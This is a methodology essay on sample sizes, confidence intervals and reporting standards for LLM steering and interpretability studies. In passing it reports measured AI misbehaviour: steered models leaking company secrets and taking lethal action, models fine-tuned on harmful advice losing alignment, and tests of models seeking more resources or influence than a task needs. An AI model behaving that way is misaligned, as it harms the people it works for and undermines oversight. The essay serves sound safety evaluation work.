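Researchers sometimes argue that an effect is too large to need error bars. Balasubramanian and Feizi answered no to the NeurIPS question about error bars and explained that all error bars were "much smaller than effect size". This can be a good argument. If a vector changes the answer in the intended direction on 18 of 20 prompts and in the opposite direction on none, it's clear without a formula that the vector has an effect.

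The next table gives the smallest rise that an experiment with separate prompts in each condition would detect with 80% power. The figures for 20 trials are approximate.

| Trials per condition | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 points | 38 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 26 points |
| 200 | 12 points | 14 points |

Running the same prompts in both conditions can make smaller differences detectable, but the exact McNemar test needs at least six prompts to change outcome, all in the same direction, to reach significance at the 5% level. That is a net change of 30 percentage points with 20 prompts and 12 points with 50 prompts.

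By this standard, some small studies have clearly established their effects. Panickssery and colleagues raised a model's average probability of choosing the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 on 50 questions. They did not report a yes-or-no rate, but the two averages are enough to calculate the largest possible error. The error would be largest if every probability was 0 or 1 and as many questions as possible moved away from the corrigible answer. Even then, the interval for the 26-point rise is about 6 to 46 points.

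The argument holds for only some of Balasubramanian and Feizi's own results. In the secret-word test, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations) found the word 80% of the time, HARP 73% and the sparse autoencoder 51%. The oracle's 7-point lead over HARP has an interval of −1 to 15 points if all 200 answers for each method are treated as independent and unpaired, so the data don't show which is better. They also don't support the paper's conclusion that the two methods match, because the oracle could be 15 points ahead.

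The test used only 20 words, and some words may be easier for one method than another. If the words are treated as independent, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.47 times the standard deviation, across words, of the difference between methods. For the interval around a 7-point lead to exclude zero, that standard deviation would have to be below 15 points, so the oracle would need a similar lead on nearly every word. The oracle's 29-point lead over the sparse autoencoder is probably real, because its interval would exclude zero with a standard deviation of up to about 62 points.

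A large difference can also be real but attributed to the wrong cause. In the rerun of *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, the commenter steered the model with a random vector and with its reverse. At a strength of 0.3, the model leaked company secrets in 48% of runs with the random vector and in 94% with its reverse. The difference is 46 points, with an interval of 31 to 61 if each rate comes from 50 independent runs. Chance in the outputs cannot explain a difference that large, even though the vector doesn't represent any particular concept.

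At the same strength, the automated-grading vector changed the leaking rate by 58 points, from 34% to 92%. This result is much less decisive when compared with the random vector's effect. The evidence is stronger for lethal action, where the automated-grading vector changed the rate by 70 points and the random vector changed it by 18. Testing one random vector doesn't show how much random vectors typically change the rate, so a study that relies on large effects should test several.

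Some studies also use few trials because they are exploratory. A researcher deciding what to study next can learn a lot from 20 prompts. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes between describing one model and drawing conclusions about models in general, and argues that interpretability research usually aims to do the second. For general conclusions, the models themselves are a sample, and most studies include very few models.

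Trott tested four model sizes, with nine training runs per size that began from different random starting values. He looked for attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that focus on the preceding token. These heads emerged at similar points in training across all 36 models, but their positions within the network varied much more. Someone studying only one model could have reported the timing and the position with equal confidence, because one model can't show how much each varies between runs.

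Szablewski and colleagues found that the training method affected how easily interpretability tools could reveal a quirk, even when models displayed the quirk about equally often. Rankings of the training methods often changed with the quirk or the base model. Changing the order of the training data usually made little difference, although they tested this for only one quirk. They recommend against treating any single model's result as meaningful on its own.

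Long running times can justify a small sample for some outcomes. Hahami and colleagues needed only one pass through an 8-billion-parameter model for each answer. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* also tested the model on 100 software tasks, each of which could take up to 6,600 seconds. One attempt at every task could take up to 183 hours of running time per steering strength. A team running such a test may have to accept a half-width of 10 points, but it can still report that half-width.

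### A drift instrument with known errors

Kaplan's October 2026 study measures changes caused by fine-tuning, but its design is also useful for steering evaluations. It checks the evaluation for measurement errors before using it. The main test has 30 questions about whether a model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs. Each question has six paraphrases, but the analysis counts only the questions as independent units.

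The null test compares a model with itself. Every version of each model answered every paraphrase twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. Across 40 versions, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero twice, the number expected at a 5% error rate. This is a fairly weak check, however, because two errors in 40 are compatible with a true error rate of anywhere from 1% to 17%.

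The positive control shows that the instrument can detect an expected change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on entirely harmful medical advice and compared it with a version trained on correct advice. The share of aligned answers fell by 12 points. He then varied the share of harmful advice to see how much was needed for a detectable change.

| Harmful share of training data | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
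|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

With reasoning on, training on data that was 75% harmful produced no detectable change (95% interval −3.2 to 1.4 points), so more trials would only have confirmed that the change was small. The same model showed a 30-point fall when reasoning was turned off.

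Kaplan also reports the smallest change that each comparison would detect with 80% power. For the comparison at 75% with reasoning on, this is 3.2 points. It is this precise with only 30 questions because each question contributes 12 answers per version, the comparison is paired, and nearly all the answers are aligned, so they vary little. With reasoning off, the smallest detectable change in similar comparisons is about 6.5 to 8 points, and about 8 to 11 for Llama 3.1 8B. In a separate test with 35 harmful requests and no paraphrases, it is 11 to 23 points.

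When a comparison finds nothing, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. For the 75% result, this is about 3 points either way. This tells readers that any drift is probably smaller than 3 points, which they can compare with the smallest change that matters to them. Kaplan uses 5 points as a reference, but did not fix that limit before taking the measurements. An earlier version of the method, for testing whether cheaper ways of running a model reduce its quality, used limits fixed in advance. That is better practice because it prevents anyone from choosing a limit to fit the result.

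Variation between servers also limits precision, and asking more questions would not remove it. Results for the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so Kaplan warns against reading differences of that size as drift when the versions ran on different servers.

A steering study can copy most of this design with little extra work. Two unsteered runs on the same prompts provide the null test. A vector that other researchers have shown to work provides the positive control, and several steering strengths replace the different shares of harmful data.

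### What to report with a steering rate

A report of a steering rate should state:

1. The model, layer, steering strength and vector length, and how many examples went into the vector.
2. The population of prompts and how the researchers chose prompts from it.
3. The numbers of prompts, samples per prompt and yes answers in each condition, with incoherent outputs counted separately.
4. The rates without steering and with random vectors, on the same prompts.
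5. A 95% interval for the rate or difference, and whether its independent unit is the output, prompt, concept or vector.
6. How many settings the researchers tried, and whether they measured the final rate on new prompts.
7. How the researchers graded the outputs, and the judge's error rates if they used one.
8. The smallest effect that the experiment could have detected, especially if it found none.

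Applied to the sentence-location result from Hahami and colleagues, the list gives a statement like this:

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct picked the sentence with the injected concept in 88% of 500 predictions, against 10% by chance. We drew 50 sets of ten sentences from a list of 100 and tested each set ten times, with the injection in a different position each time. Treating each set as one unit gives a 95% interval of 76% to 94%. We used ten concepts and added vectors of length one at layer 2 with a strength of 5, the best of 77 combinations of layer and strength. We counted the highest-scoring sentence number as the answer, so the test needed no judge.

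Choosing the best of 77 settings matters little for the claim that the model beats chance. If the model had been guessing, the best setting would probably have scored about 13% or 14%, far below 88%. The small number of concepts matters more for anyone who wants to apply the 88% to other concepts. Depending on how much the ten concepts differed, the half-width for concepts in general could be as large as 25 points. Publishing the rate for each concept would let readers calculate this half-width.
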